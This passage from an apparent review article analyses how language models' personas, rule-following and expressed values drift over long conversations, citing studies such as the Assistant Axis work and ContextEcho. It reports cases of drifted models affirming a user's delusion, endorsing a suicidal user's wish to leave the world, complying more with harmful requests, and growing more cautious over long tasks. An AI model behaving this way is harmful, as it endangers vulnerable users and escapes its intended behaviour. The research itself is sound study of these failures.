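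where A₀ is the answer before the dialogue and A_t is the answer to the same question at turn t. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so drift is 0 for answers with the same meaning, and its highest possible value is 2. A separate call to the model asks the questions, which keeps them out of the dialogue.

The experiments paired a simulated client, such as an anxious person with money troubles, with a chatbot playing a listener. Drift grew over dialogues of up to 20 messages, partly because of how the software labelled the transcript. Chat models are built to take messages labelled as the user's or the assistant's. When two chatbots share one transcript, those labels can be wrong for one of them, so it treats its partner's messages as its own. Relabelling the history as "self" and "partner" for each chatbot lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question.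 For DeepSeek's answers about motivation, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The effect on *echoing*, in which one chatbot takes over the other's role, was much larger. Human annotators found it in 9 to 82 percent of sampled conversations with the shared labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new ones. (An automated judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent.)

This makes sense if a model treats its own earlier replies as the most direct evidence of its character. Labeling the partner's messages as the model's own would then turn the partner's style into evidence about the model. Some of the drift in conversations between chatbots may therefore come from the test software and would not appear in ordinary chats with people. Li and colleagues arranged the transcript from the agent's own viewpoint, so this fault probably doesn't explain their results.

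The distance from an assigned persona doesn't show what the chatbot is drifting toward. In one of the *SPASM* dialogues, a client who was supposed to need financial advice soon asked whether its partner had considered making a budget, and later told it, "You've got this." This counts as echoing because the partner had the role of the helper. But the partner was instructed not to be overly supportive, so the client's encouragement resembles the default Assistant at least as much as the partner. *SPASM* lists both the pull of the trained assistant and feedback between the chatbots as possible causes. Measuring how far each answer is from the partner's answer and from the answer the same model gives without a persona would help separate them.

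### Rules that a model can recite but doesn't follow

A model may break a rule because it can no longer retrieve the rule, or because the rule no longer influences the reply enough. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tried to distinguish these two causes. Each of their dialogues opens with a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continues with related requests that never repeat it. They scored replies from seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. After each failure, they asked the model, in a copy of the same conversation, to list its active instructions. The model stated the rule correctly in 70 of 79 failures, or 89 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar for the other models, at 27 of 32.

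A lower mixing weight could produce this gap between compliance and recall without any separate mechanism. With the numbers used earlier for the ship's cook, a default of −4 in log-odds and a fresh instruction worth 6, the model follows the rule 88 percent of the time. If the instruction's influence drops to 3, this falls to 27 percent. When someone asks the model what its instructions are, the default works only weakly against the correct answer. If the default is −1 there, the same drop in influence lowers correct recall from 99 percent to 88 percent.

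The main results show little sign that the rule's influence was falling, though. The average success rate was 90.9 percent at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model, already succeeded only 64 percent of the time at turn 3. Fading therefore can't explain most of the failures.

The figure of 89 percent is also doubtful, because a reply counted as a failure if it broke the rule or if it handled the user's latest request badly. Zhu and Yuan scored the two separately in a small check of 70 replies. Of the 30 failures, 17 had obeyed the rule and only mishandled the request. The other 13 broke the rule, and the models could recite it in just 3 of those cases. (Recall may be understated here, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to state its instructions in at least one case.)

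Their better test used programs to check the rule alone, with six models and conversations of up to 50 turns. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 replies, even though they could recite it in all seven cases. However, five of the seven failures involved counting something within the reply. A model that miscounts while trying to write a set number of words has not returned to its default or copied anyone, so the mixing weight does not explain its error. Violations also did not clearly increase with conversation length, since there were 4 at turn 12 and 3 at turn 30.

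Lost personas fit the mixing account better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a formal Victorian correspondent, kept up the style for several turns, then answered an emotional message in casual modern English. Zhu and Yuan report that emotional messages set off 71 percent of the persona failures they sampled. These failures look like returns to the default triggered by the latest message, rather than a gradual loss of the persona's influence with age.

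### A null result between four and ten turns

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of conversation length on rule-following. Its conversations have 4 to 10 user turns and contain one to three format rules, such as requiring the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. The model under test writes only the final reply, and a program checks it. Across 14 models, the share of tasks solved rose by 0.53 percentage points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The data are therefore consistent with a change between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 9 as conversations lengthen from 4 to 10 turns. Models also followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from just before the end.

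In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow rules over 50 turns. They took rules from real chats, such as a demand that every response be snarky, and discarded any that models tend to satisfy without being asked. With a single rule in the first message, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last.

Conversation length may not fully explain the difference, because rules in *SEQUOR* could fade within ten turns. If the loss in *SEQUOR* were spread evenly, six turns would account for only about 3 percent, which *COMPLEXIF* could easily miss. But Canaverde and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level with each new rule and then declined again, often more steeply than at the beginning. This is the best evidence in either benchmark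 that instructions fade. A model at turn 41 could follow a new rule as well as at turn 1, so neither the length of the conversation nor a general loss of skill can explain the decline.

The results most likely conflict because the models read different kinds of earlier replies. In *SEQUOR*, a model reads its own replies, including any that break the rule, and each lapse makes further lapses more likely. In *COMPLEXIF*, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the earlier replies, and in the printed example from the format tasks, these follow the rules. Such replies demonstrate the instruction again at every turn. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, also uses earlier replies that obey the rules. Models there followed their instructions at least as well in longer tasks as in shorter ones, and the paper gives the same explanation. Rerunning *COMPLEXIF* with each model's own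 earlier replies would test this directly.

Conflicting requests may matter too. The simulated users in *COMPLEXIF* ask only for content, never for a format that could contradict a rule. Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task includes such requests. In the example they print, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, while GPT-4.1 kept to it throughout.

Xu and colleagues' task selection could also hide an effect of length. They kept a conversation only if the strong model that wrote the earlier replies could satisfy every rule in at least one of eight final replies. If length makes rules harder to follow, this filter removes the long conversations where the effect is strongest. Many of the remaining tasks were too hard to reveal fading, because compliance can't decline if a model fails to follow a rule even when it is new. The models satisfied only 37.5 percent of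 the individual rules, and in one analysis 36 percent of the tasks were not solved by any of the 14 models. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that conversation length is partly confounded with the age of the rules, because the first rule always appears in the opening message and is therefore as old as the conversation.

Personas and instructions seem to fade less in newer and stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in *SEQUOR*, lost at most 12 percent with a single rule. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests whether voice agents can resume a task after an interruption, the log-odds of success fell by an average of 0.053 per turn for open-weight models and 0.016 for closed ones. Over 20 turns, a model that started at 88 percent would drop to about 72 percent at the first rate and 84 percent at the second. *IHBench* measures task success, not persona, and the difference between open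 and closed models could come from training data, size or audio handling. Model strength is unlikely to explain the null result in *COMPLEXIF*, which includes models as small as Qwen3.5 4B.

### What a sound measurement needs

A probe can change the behavior it measures. Asking a model playing a ship's cook about life at sea adds another in-character reply to the conversation, and asking it to recite its rules serves as a reminder. Researchers should therefore run each probe on a copy of the conversation (a fork) and then discard the copy. Most of these studies do this, but none also uses both of the controls that would show why an instruction faded and what replaced it.

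| Study | Longest test | Forked probe | Fresh instruction at the same length | Comparison without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 rounds | Yes | No | No |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Over 100 rounds | Yes | No | Yes |
| *SPASM* | 20 messages | Yes | No | No |
| Zhu and Yuan | 50 turns | Yes | Only after failures | No |
| Canaverde and colleagues | 50 turns | No, every reply counts | Yes | Only to select rules |
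| Xu and colleagues | 10 turns | Yes | Partly | No |

Suppose the cook's replies are gruff 90 percent of the time at the start and 50 percent after forty turns. The length-matched control uses the same forty turns but gives the instruction only at the end. If 90 percent of the replies are then gruff, the original instruction had lost influence with age. If only 50 percent are, the conversation's length or content makes the persona harder to play. Using neutral filler of the same length would separate the effect of length from that of content.

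A researcher can make the comparison without the instruction in two ways. One is to delete the cook prompt and leave the forty turns as they are, which shows how much the prompt still contributes beyond the replies it has already shaped. The other is to rerun the whole conversation without the prompt, so that the new replies show what the default has become after that conversation. If these replies sound like the ordinary Assistant and the cook's replies are becoming more like them, the drift is a return to the default. But the context is also changing the default if the new replies are as dreamy as the user's messages.

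Researchers testing whether a model remembers its rule should ask it to recite the rule after successes as well as failures. If models recite the rule after 89 percent of failures but after every success, forgetting may explain some of the failures. It doesn't explain them if the rate is also 89 percent after successes.

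## How models leave their default assistant persona

A model with no assigned role starts in its trained Assistant persona, so if its character changes during a conversation, it has moved away from that default rather than returned to it. Lu and colleagues studied this case in January 2026. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks how closely it keeps to the Assistant persona, then measured the model's position along that direction throughout whole conversations.

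### The Assistant Axis

The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the 275 roles ranged from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and swarm. Another model wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 answers per role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers in which the model did not play the role, then averaged the model's internal activity over the rest to get a vector for each role.

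The direction along which these vectors differ most is almost the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators are at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans are at the other. The default Assistant is very close to the consultants' end, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine directions, so the first direction seems to measure resemblance to the Assistant.

The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of the same thing:

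axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average activity when fully in a role.

A reply's position is how far its activity extends along this direction, and a higher value means a more Assistant-like reply. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activity along it while the models wrote. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When pushed away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed harder, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

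The direction already exists before post-training. Pushing two purely pretrained models towards its Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and mention a religious purpose less often. This fits the idea that post-training mainly changes a character's prior probability.

A single line can't capture everything about a character, though. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. All the persona directions together account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activity across ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably comes from the replies' subject and wording.

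### Which conversations move the model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt.

In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved much further towards the other end. This happened in all three models, regardless of whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

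The researchers also grouped the user messages by the replies they led to. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter draft kept the model near the Assistant. The model moved away when users pressed it about its own workings while accusing it of hiding behind its training, demanded to know what its experience feels like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful, such as hands that shook too badly for a pottery class.

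In the first three kinds, the user more or less asks for another character, but the user with shaking hands does not. The model plausibly drifts because, in the documents it learned from, the person who answers such a confession is usually a friend or partner and rarely a consultant. The message would then be evidence about who is replying, even though it contains no instruction and no example of the new voice.

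### From drift to harm

A model can leave the Assistant persona without doing any harm. To test how often harm follows, Lu and colleagues started 2,750 short conversations, each with one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, and recorded the position of the first reply. They then continued each conversation with 440 different harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these shows that position accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest depends on the role. For example, the model complied more often as a demon than as an angel. First replies close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

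These models were told to play a role, so the test doesn't show that a model that drifts without such an instruction becomes equally compliant. The evidence for that is a handful of case studies. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. The model first described its purpose as providing assistance, but later told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout the conversation. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea and did not recognise it as an emergency.

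Qwen 3 32B behaved similarly with a user who believed they were awakening an AI. It hedged at first about whether it was aware, but after repeated pushback, and after the user mentioned that their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the same user messages while holding activity along the axis within its normal range, the replies in both cases became safer, which suggests that the position on the axis helped cause the harm.

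### Whether earlier messages add up

The slow decline in these cases could come from evidence accumulating over many turns. It could also come from a model responding only to the latest message, because the users' messages became more extreme as well. Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by converting about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and testing how well each message predicts the next reply. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

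That would mean earlier messages have little lasting effect on the persona, so ρ, in the earlier notation for forgetting, would be close to zero. If a user switched from discussing grief to discussing spreadsheets, the model would return to the Assistant persona almost at once. A long conversation would be dangerous mainly because of what people say late in it.

The effect of a single message is hard to separate from the effect of the conversation before it. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, people write the tenth message of a therapy conversation in response to the previous nine. The tenth message therefore carries information about the earlier ones, and it can predict the model's position even if the whole history caused it.

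Because of this problem, even a model with perfect memory can produce the same numbers. Suppose half the conversations are about coding and leave the model where it was. In the other half, about therapy, each message moves the model one unit away from the Assistant, and nothing ever fades. Each conversation lasts 15 turns, and the measurements have random noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The topic of the latest message alone then explains 61 percent of the variation in position, but only 11 percent of the variation in the change from one turn to the next, because the noise in that change is larger than a single step.

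A model with no memory can also match the numbers if the latest message explains 65 percent of the variation in position and the effects of neighbouring messages correlate at 0.55 because people tend to stay on a subject.

| | Variation in position explained | Variation in change explained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by Lu and colleagues | 53–77% | 10% |
| Invented model that never forgets | 61% | 11% |
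| Invented model without memory | 65% | 10% |

The measurement is evidence against drift that builds up from large, unrelated pushes. If drift worked that way, the latest message would predict the change in position well and the position itself badly, but the researchers found the reverse.

One of the case studies gives some evidence that earlier messages also affect the persona. A user's first message told Qwen to be a broker who deals in inside information, and for several turns the model answered unethical questions. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the replies moved back towards the Assistant over a number of turns. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns. If only the latest message mattered, the explanations about trading should not have affected this answer. But the user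 hadn't asked about a passport before, so the model might have refused half the time even without those explanations.

### The same question after a different history

A cleaner test keeps the last message fixed and changes only what came before it. *ContextEcho*, first published in May 2026 and later revised, does this with real sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. The researchers fork a session at some point and ask one personal question. They ask the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and arrangement of turns.

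The main results use five of the 25 questions, all about the model as a programmer (for example, its favourite programming language). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). An answer that begins by disclaiming any personal preferences scores 2 or 3, while one that names Python and praises how quickly it gives feedback scores 0. The gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

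The researchers gave one session of 1,242 user turns to 23 models from ten organisations, nearly all of them at 12 points along its length. In 17 of the 23, the gap was at least 0.30. A selection shows how much the models differ (the gaps come from unrounded scores):

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
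| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The last message was the same in both conditions, so the history must have caused the difference. Most of these models therefore carry something forward from earlier text, even though the regression on user messages seemed to imply otherwise.

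*ContextEcho* treats the stability of Opus 4.1 as a puzzle because the other Claude models drift. Opus 4.1 already talked freely about its preferences after meaningless filler text, so its score could fall by less than one point further. This may partly explain its stability. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability because its score started high and stayed high. The rubric compares every model with one fixed idea of an assistant, which may not match each model's own default.

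The change is also much milder than in the distressed-user cases. Answers to "Who are you?" and "Are you a person?" hardly changed, with an average gap of 0.09 among six of the models that drifted. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models. The models still presented themselves as AI assistants, but they spoke more freely about their tastes and relationships.

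A second test used a program instead of a judge to check whether models replied with a single command, as asked, with no introduction or formatting. Across three sessions, the four Claude models in the table's panel complied less often after real work than after filler, by 18 to 53 percentage points. But when a request to Sonnet 4.6 specified the exact characters of the answer, the session had no effect. So some of the drift shows up as wordiness, and a strict enough request removes it.

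### Early drift that does not grow

The revised study extends the measurement to 57 sessions from 29 people. Of these sessions, 32 used Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 used OpenAI's Codex CLI, and they range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. When the study tested Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17. The gap was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and shrank by 0.04 between the first and last thirds of a session.

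This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it looks, because in the main runs the model read only a fixed window of roughly 30,000 characters rather than the whole session. It had no more text in its context at step 8,000 than at step 1,000, so even a model that never forgets anything would show a level line.

A rerun in which the models read everything up to the checkpoint is more informative. In that rerun, the gap changed by 0.01 between the start and the end, with a 95 percent interval from −0.17 to 0.18. This rules out drift that climbs steeply over thousands of steps, but the gap could still have doubled, because it averaged only 0.17.

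The gap does grow somewhat near the start, before the window fills. Haiku 4.5's gap was 0.24 after one step, 0.64 after five and 1.00 after a hundred, though each figure is uncertain by about 0.4 or 0.5 either way. Together with the late onset in Sonnet 4.6, this fits evidence that accumulates over a few dozen messages and then has no further effect, either because older text loses influence or because the model has already settled on a character.

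The size of the gap also depends on the baseline. For Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.17 against placeholder text and 0.68 against an empty context, so placeholder text alone produced roughly three quarters of the shift from a fresh chat. The definition of drift used so far compares the model's behavior with its behavior when there is no conversation at all, which makes 0.68 the relevant figure. The mixing account does not obviously predict a shift from placeholder text, which supports no particular persona, though such text might still be evidence that this is not an ordinary chat.

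### Compaction

The 57 sessions include 169 compactions, each of which should have removed much of whatever was causing the drift. On average, the gap was 0.03 smaller after a compaction than before, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.02. *ContextEcho* had defined changes within 0.08 in either direction as negligible, and the whole interval falls within that limit, so compaction neither reset the drift nor made it worse.

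This result does not necessarily contradict the mixing account. In the session that all 23 models read, the researchers took their "after" measurement 100 steps after each compaction, but their onset curves show that drift can appear within 25 steps. A compaction that completely removed the drift would therefore look the same as one that did nothing, because the agent would have drifted again before the measurement. The comparison across 169 events has the same weakness to the extent that its measurements were also delayed. Probing the first reply after the summary would resolve the question, as would writing the summary in a deliberately different voice.

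### Counting words or recognising a kind of conversation

Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted Sonnet 5 about as much as the real history did, with differences of 0.02 and 0.01 that were indistinguishable from zero. If the shift depended on the particular story in a session, the order of events should have mattered. *ContextEcho* concludes that the shift comes from real agent work in general.

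This resembles how older topic mixtures identify a kind of text. But the shuffling result can't distinguish identifying the kind of text from counting words, because a cache would hold the same words whether or not the session was shuffled. Unrelated sessions are a better test, although an imperfect one because programmers share much of their vocabulary.

The range of questions that shifted is stronger evidence that the models do something a cache could not. Questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", shifted by 0.63 on average among the same six drifting models, about as much as the questions on coding (0.61). A debugging session contains few words about friendship, so a cache would have little to count. The models seem to have inferred something about how the speaker talks and applied it to a new subject.

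Models may drift in response to the manner of the assistant in the conversation more than to the subject. On the same model, Claude Code sessions produced about twice as much drift as Codex CLI sessions, even though nearly all the sessions in both groups were programming work. The assistant's messages in the two groups came from different agents, each with its own manner. This would also explain why some models needed several messages to drift, since a single request is enough to identify the subject as programming but reveals little about the character of the assistant that answers. This explanation is still a guess, because the two groups of sessions also came from different people with different projects.

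The same detail limits the comparison between companies. A Claude model wrote the session that all 23 models read, so the "drift" in GPT-5 or Gemini is the effect of a model reading another assistant's replies as if it had written them. It is unknown whether those models would drift as far on their own replies.

This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, partly because the two studies measured different replies. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* measured replies to personal questions asked after the coding. A model can be entirely Assistant-like while it fixes a bug and still answer a later question about its tastes in a new way.

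The two instruments may also measure different properties. *ContextEcho* reports a further experiment in which Qwen 3 32B was pushed back towards the Assistant end of the axis after it had read a session. The model's position on the axis recovered, but the judge's scores fell by 0.24 instead of recovering. A model can therefore return to its usual position on the Assistant Axis and still give answers that the judge counts as drifted. The experiment covered only one model and one layer of the network, so a broader intervention might have worked.

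### The judges disagree, and so do the newest models

The average gap of 0.17 for Sonnet 5 depends on which model scores the answers. When judges from five model families rated the same answers, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and the highest came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge used for the main results. The consensus was 0.04 across all five judges and 0.03 across the Claude and GPT judges, with an interval for the latter that includes zero. So it isn't clear that Sonnet 5 drifts relative to filler.

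The judges agree much more closely on models with larger gaps. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both found an average gap of 0.32 across 19 models in the earlier panel. For Haiku 4.5, the two judges put the gap at 0.90 and 0.82 with 125 answers per condition. They seemed to contradict each other in a smaller check only because it used five answers per condition. All five families of judges ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

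In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models. The gaps below all come from the Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge, with ten sessions per model:

| Model | Month of test (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | July | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.04 |
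| GPT-6 | September | 0.01 |

Opus 5's gap is more than four times the full spread between judges on Sonnet 5, so it would probably remain under a different judge. Fable 5.1's gap is small enough that another judge might have scored it at zero or below. Newer models don't always drift less, since Opus 5 replaced a model that hardly drifted. Anthropic's models have both the largest gap and some of the smallest, so the developer alone doesn't explain how much a model drifts.

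### When models talk to each other

In all these experiments, the model talked with a person or with another model playing one. Two models left to talk to each other have no such partner to keep them on a task. In the best-known example, described by Anthropic in 2025 and recounted by Ko and Geiping, over 90 percent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to strings of symbols with almost no words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

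Ko and Geiping relay one proposed explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's warmth. A tendency that grew by 10 percent with every reply would be nearly seven times as strong after 20 replies, while one that shrank by 10 percent each time would fall to 12 percent of its original strength. A small difference in how a model responds to its own style could therefore determine whether two copies stay sober or grow steadily warmer.

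A June 2026 study by Ko and Geiping bears on the urn argument. Copies of the same model debated each other on 20 controversial topics. The debates all began in much the same place, but they formed clusters as each model's debates moved towards a different region. A Bayesian predictor that reads only its own output should not move in the same direction every time. However, the debates may not be a fair test of the argument, because each copy reads the other's replies as coming from somebody else.

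When two different models debated, Ko and Geiping measured how far each one moved towards the place where its partner ends up alone. In their terms,

final position of A = A's position alone + α × (B's position alone − A's position alone) + remainder.

This has the same form as the rearranged cache formula, with α in place of λ. On average, α was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which moved the most, and 0.27 for Claude Haiku, which moved the least. But for every model, the remainder was between 0.73 and 0.89 of the distance between the two partners' positions. This is more than the movement along the line, so a mixture of two characters is a poor description of where these debates ended.

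The size of α is also suspect, because chance alone makes it positive. If a model's final position varies at random between debates, and its debate against itself happened to end far from B, its next debate will probably end closer to B, even if B isn't taking part. A model whose endings vary more will therefore seem more malleable. Nemotron fits this explanation, since it had the most scattered endings relative to its nearest neighbour and the second-highest α. But Gemini Flash had the most distinct endings and the third-highest α, so chance doesn't explain the whole pattern.

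A judge model's ratings of the debates themselves provide better evidence. When Claude Haiku debated itself, it scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation, the habit its partners picked up. The next-highest model scored 0.12. Flattery spread in the same way from GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite. A model's partners tend to acquire the traits it shows most strongly on its own, so the context here pulls them toward another model's defaults.

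### What developers report about long conversations

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. Recent cards include multi-turn tests, and their summaries describe steady results. According to the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model performs much like Sonnet 4.6 overall but raises concerns earlier in a conversation about the purpose of a request. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports multi-turn results about level with those of Mythos 5.

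The July card for Claude Opus 5 is the most instructive because its results can be compared with an outside measurement. Anthropic found that the model's multi-turn behaviour was in line with that of Opus 4.8, except that its replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than is desirable. In the coding sessions, however, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and Opus 4.8 had a gap of 0.04. A model can evidently become much freer with its opinions after a long session without becoming less safe in the developer's tests. The reverse may also be true, so neither kind of result can replace the other.

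A multi-turn safety score does not by itself measure drift, because it is not compared with a score from a fresh chat. In one relevant comparison from the cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's own chat site improved how the models handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, so an instruction at the start still had some effect several turns later.

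In OpenAI's tests from May 2026, safe responses in long conversations improved by 16 percent when the danger was to other people and by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures compare versions of a model, so they don't measure how much either version deteriorates as a conversation goes on.

Results also depend on which interface researchers test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found large differences between the ordinary ChatGPT interface and the programming interface that nearly all researchers use. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, though still substantially. The audit also found that two conversations with almost the same average amount of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average over a whole conversation can hide whether a model improved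 or deteriorated.

Drift can also make a model more cautious. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists "caution that builds up" among the subjects on which this model needs its own advice. The phrase suggests that the model becomes more hesitant over a long task. If so, a test that counts only harmful replies would record the change as an improvement.

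## How expressed values and moral judgments shift

A model can sound exactly like its usual Assistant persona even as its answers change on gun control, or on whether a host must tell vegetarian guests that the food contains meat stock. Researchers infer a model's values from what it says and does. Geng and colleagues use three measures: stated position, where the model chooses between two opposing statements; degree of agreement, which it rates from 0 to 100; and choice of action, in a task whose options imply different views.

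In one dilemma, street artists want to perform in a public square but lack the permits for loudspeakers and projections. The model picks a statement for or against letting them perform and rates how strongly it agrees. It then plays the city official and decides what to do, and GPT-5-mini judges which side the decision supports.

The three measures can easily give different results. A rating that rises from 48 to 52 flips the stated position, while a much larger change, from 95 to 55, does not. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5, factual information changed its stated position most often, but appeals to its values moved its ratings further (35.6 points, compared with 29.4 for information).

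An agent's actions depend on more than its values. In one published example, an agent at a border checkpoint refuses entry to an applicant who has no documents, and the judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls. An agent in favour of open borders might have done the same, because the rules required documents. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tested whether persuading an agent changes how it later does web research. On most measures, persuaded and unpersuaded agents behaved alike.

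### Debate, persuasion and reading

In the debates, Geng and colleagues had two models from different families discuss moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, which one model would answer and the other refuse. Each discussion lasted ten rounds. In the persuasion runs, one model used a single technique on the other. For reading, models summarised political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, and for research they searched the web for material on the same works. The tests after reading and research used 51 political survey questions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated position changed, then the percentage in which the action changed.

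| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Information was the most effective technique for changing GPT-5's position. Claude changed its position slightly more often in response to appeals to empathy, at 29.3 percent. The gap between the two models is partly due to each facing a different opponent. Claude often refused the safety requests and convinced GPT-5 that they might be harmful, so some of GPT-5's changes probably made it more cautious.

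These percentages include any answers that would have changed if someone had asked the same question twice. For GPT-5's stated politics that can't be many, because only 1.7 percent changed after research. Chance may explain more of the changes in actions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 changed their actions about as often after a short research task as after reading whole books, as we would expect if much of the change were random.

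The models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, and conservative texts moved them further than progressive ones. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models starting out progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. The rearranged cache formula also predicts a larger shift from conservative texts, because the shift is λ times the difference between context and default.

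In a smaller test, the researchers also checked whether the sentences most relevant to each question caused the shifts. Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts, and the rate was the same when they hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. They conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than its information on the topic. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, and in 77 percent after reading only ten. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book was usually enough to change its position. This makes sense for a book that argues one outlook throughout, since hiding 200 sentences would remove only about 5 percent of an 80,000-word text.

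### Early statements and later actions

In the persuasion runs, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. A linear mixture with a single λ can't produce this difference if the default and the context's patterns stay fixed, because both changes would be proportional to λ and would reach half their final size in the same round.

The log-odds form can produce it if the two defaults differ in strength. Suppose each round adds 0.5 units of evidence, and the new view starts at −1 in log-odds for statements and −4 for actions:

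| Round | New view in statements | New view in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 73% | 12% |
| 6 | 88% | 27% |
| 8 | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 73% |

Statements and actions both rise by 71 points in the end, but in the first four rounds statements rise by 46 points and actions by only 10. The same evidence therefore shifts statements sooner than actions. A stronger default for actions is also plausible, since safety training concentrates on what models do for people.

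Claude doesn't fit this explanation. Under persuasion with information, its actions had changed more often than its statements by the end (37.8 percent against 27.2), whereas a stronger default would have made its actions change less at every round. To fit both models, the account needs a separate weight for how much the conversation affects actions, or must attribute part of Claude's figure to chance. Recording log-odds for both measures would help to decide, because the two curves should differ only by a constant if the same evidence drives them.

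### A value that nobody repeats

In these experiments the partner kept supplying new arguments. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) instead tested how models behave when a value is mentioned only once. The first turn told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of those close to them. Schwartz's theory, a standard classification of human values, calls this value benevolence. The models then answered 100 questions without a reminder. A judge model ranked each answer against texts of known intensity, which gave a score from −10 to 10.

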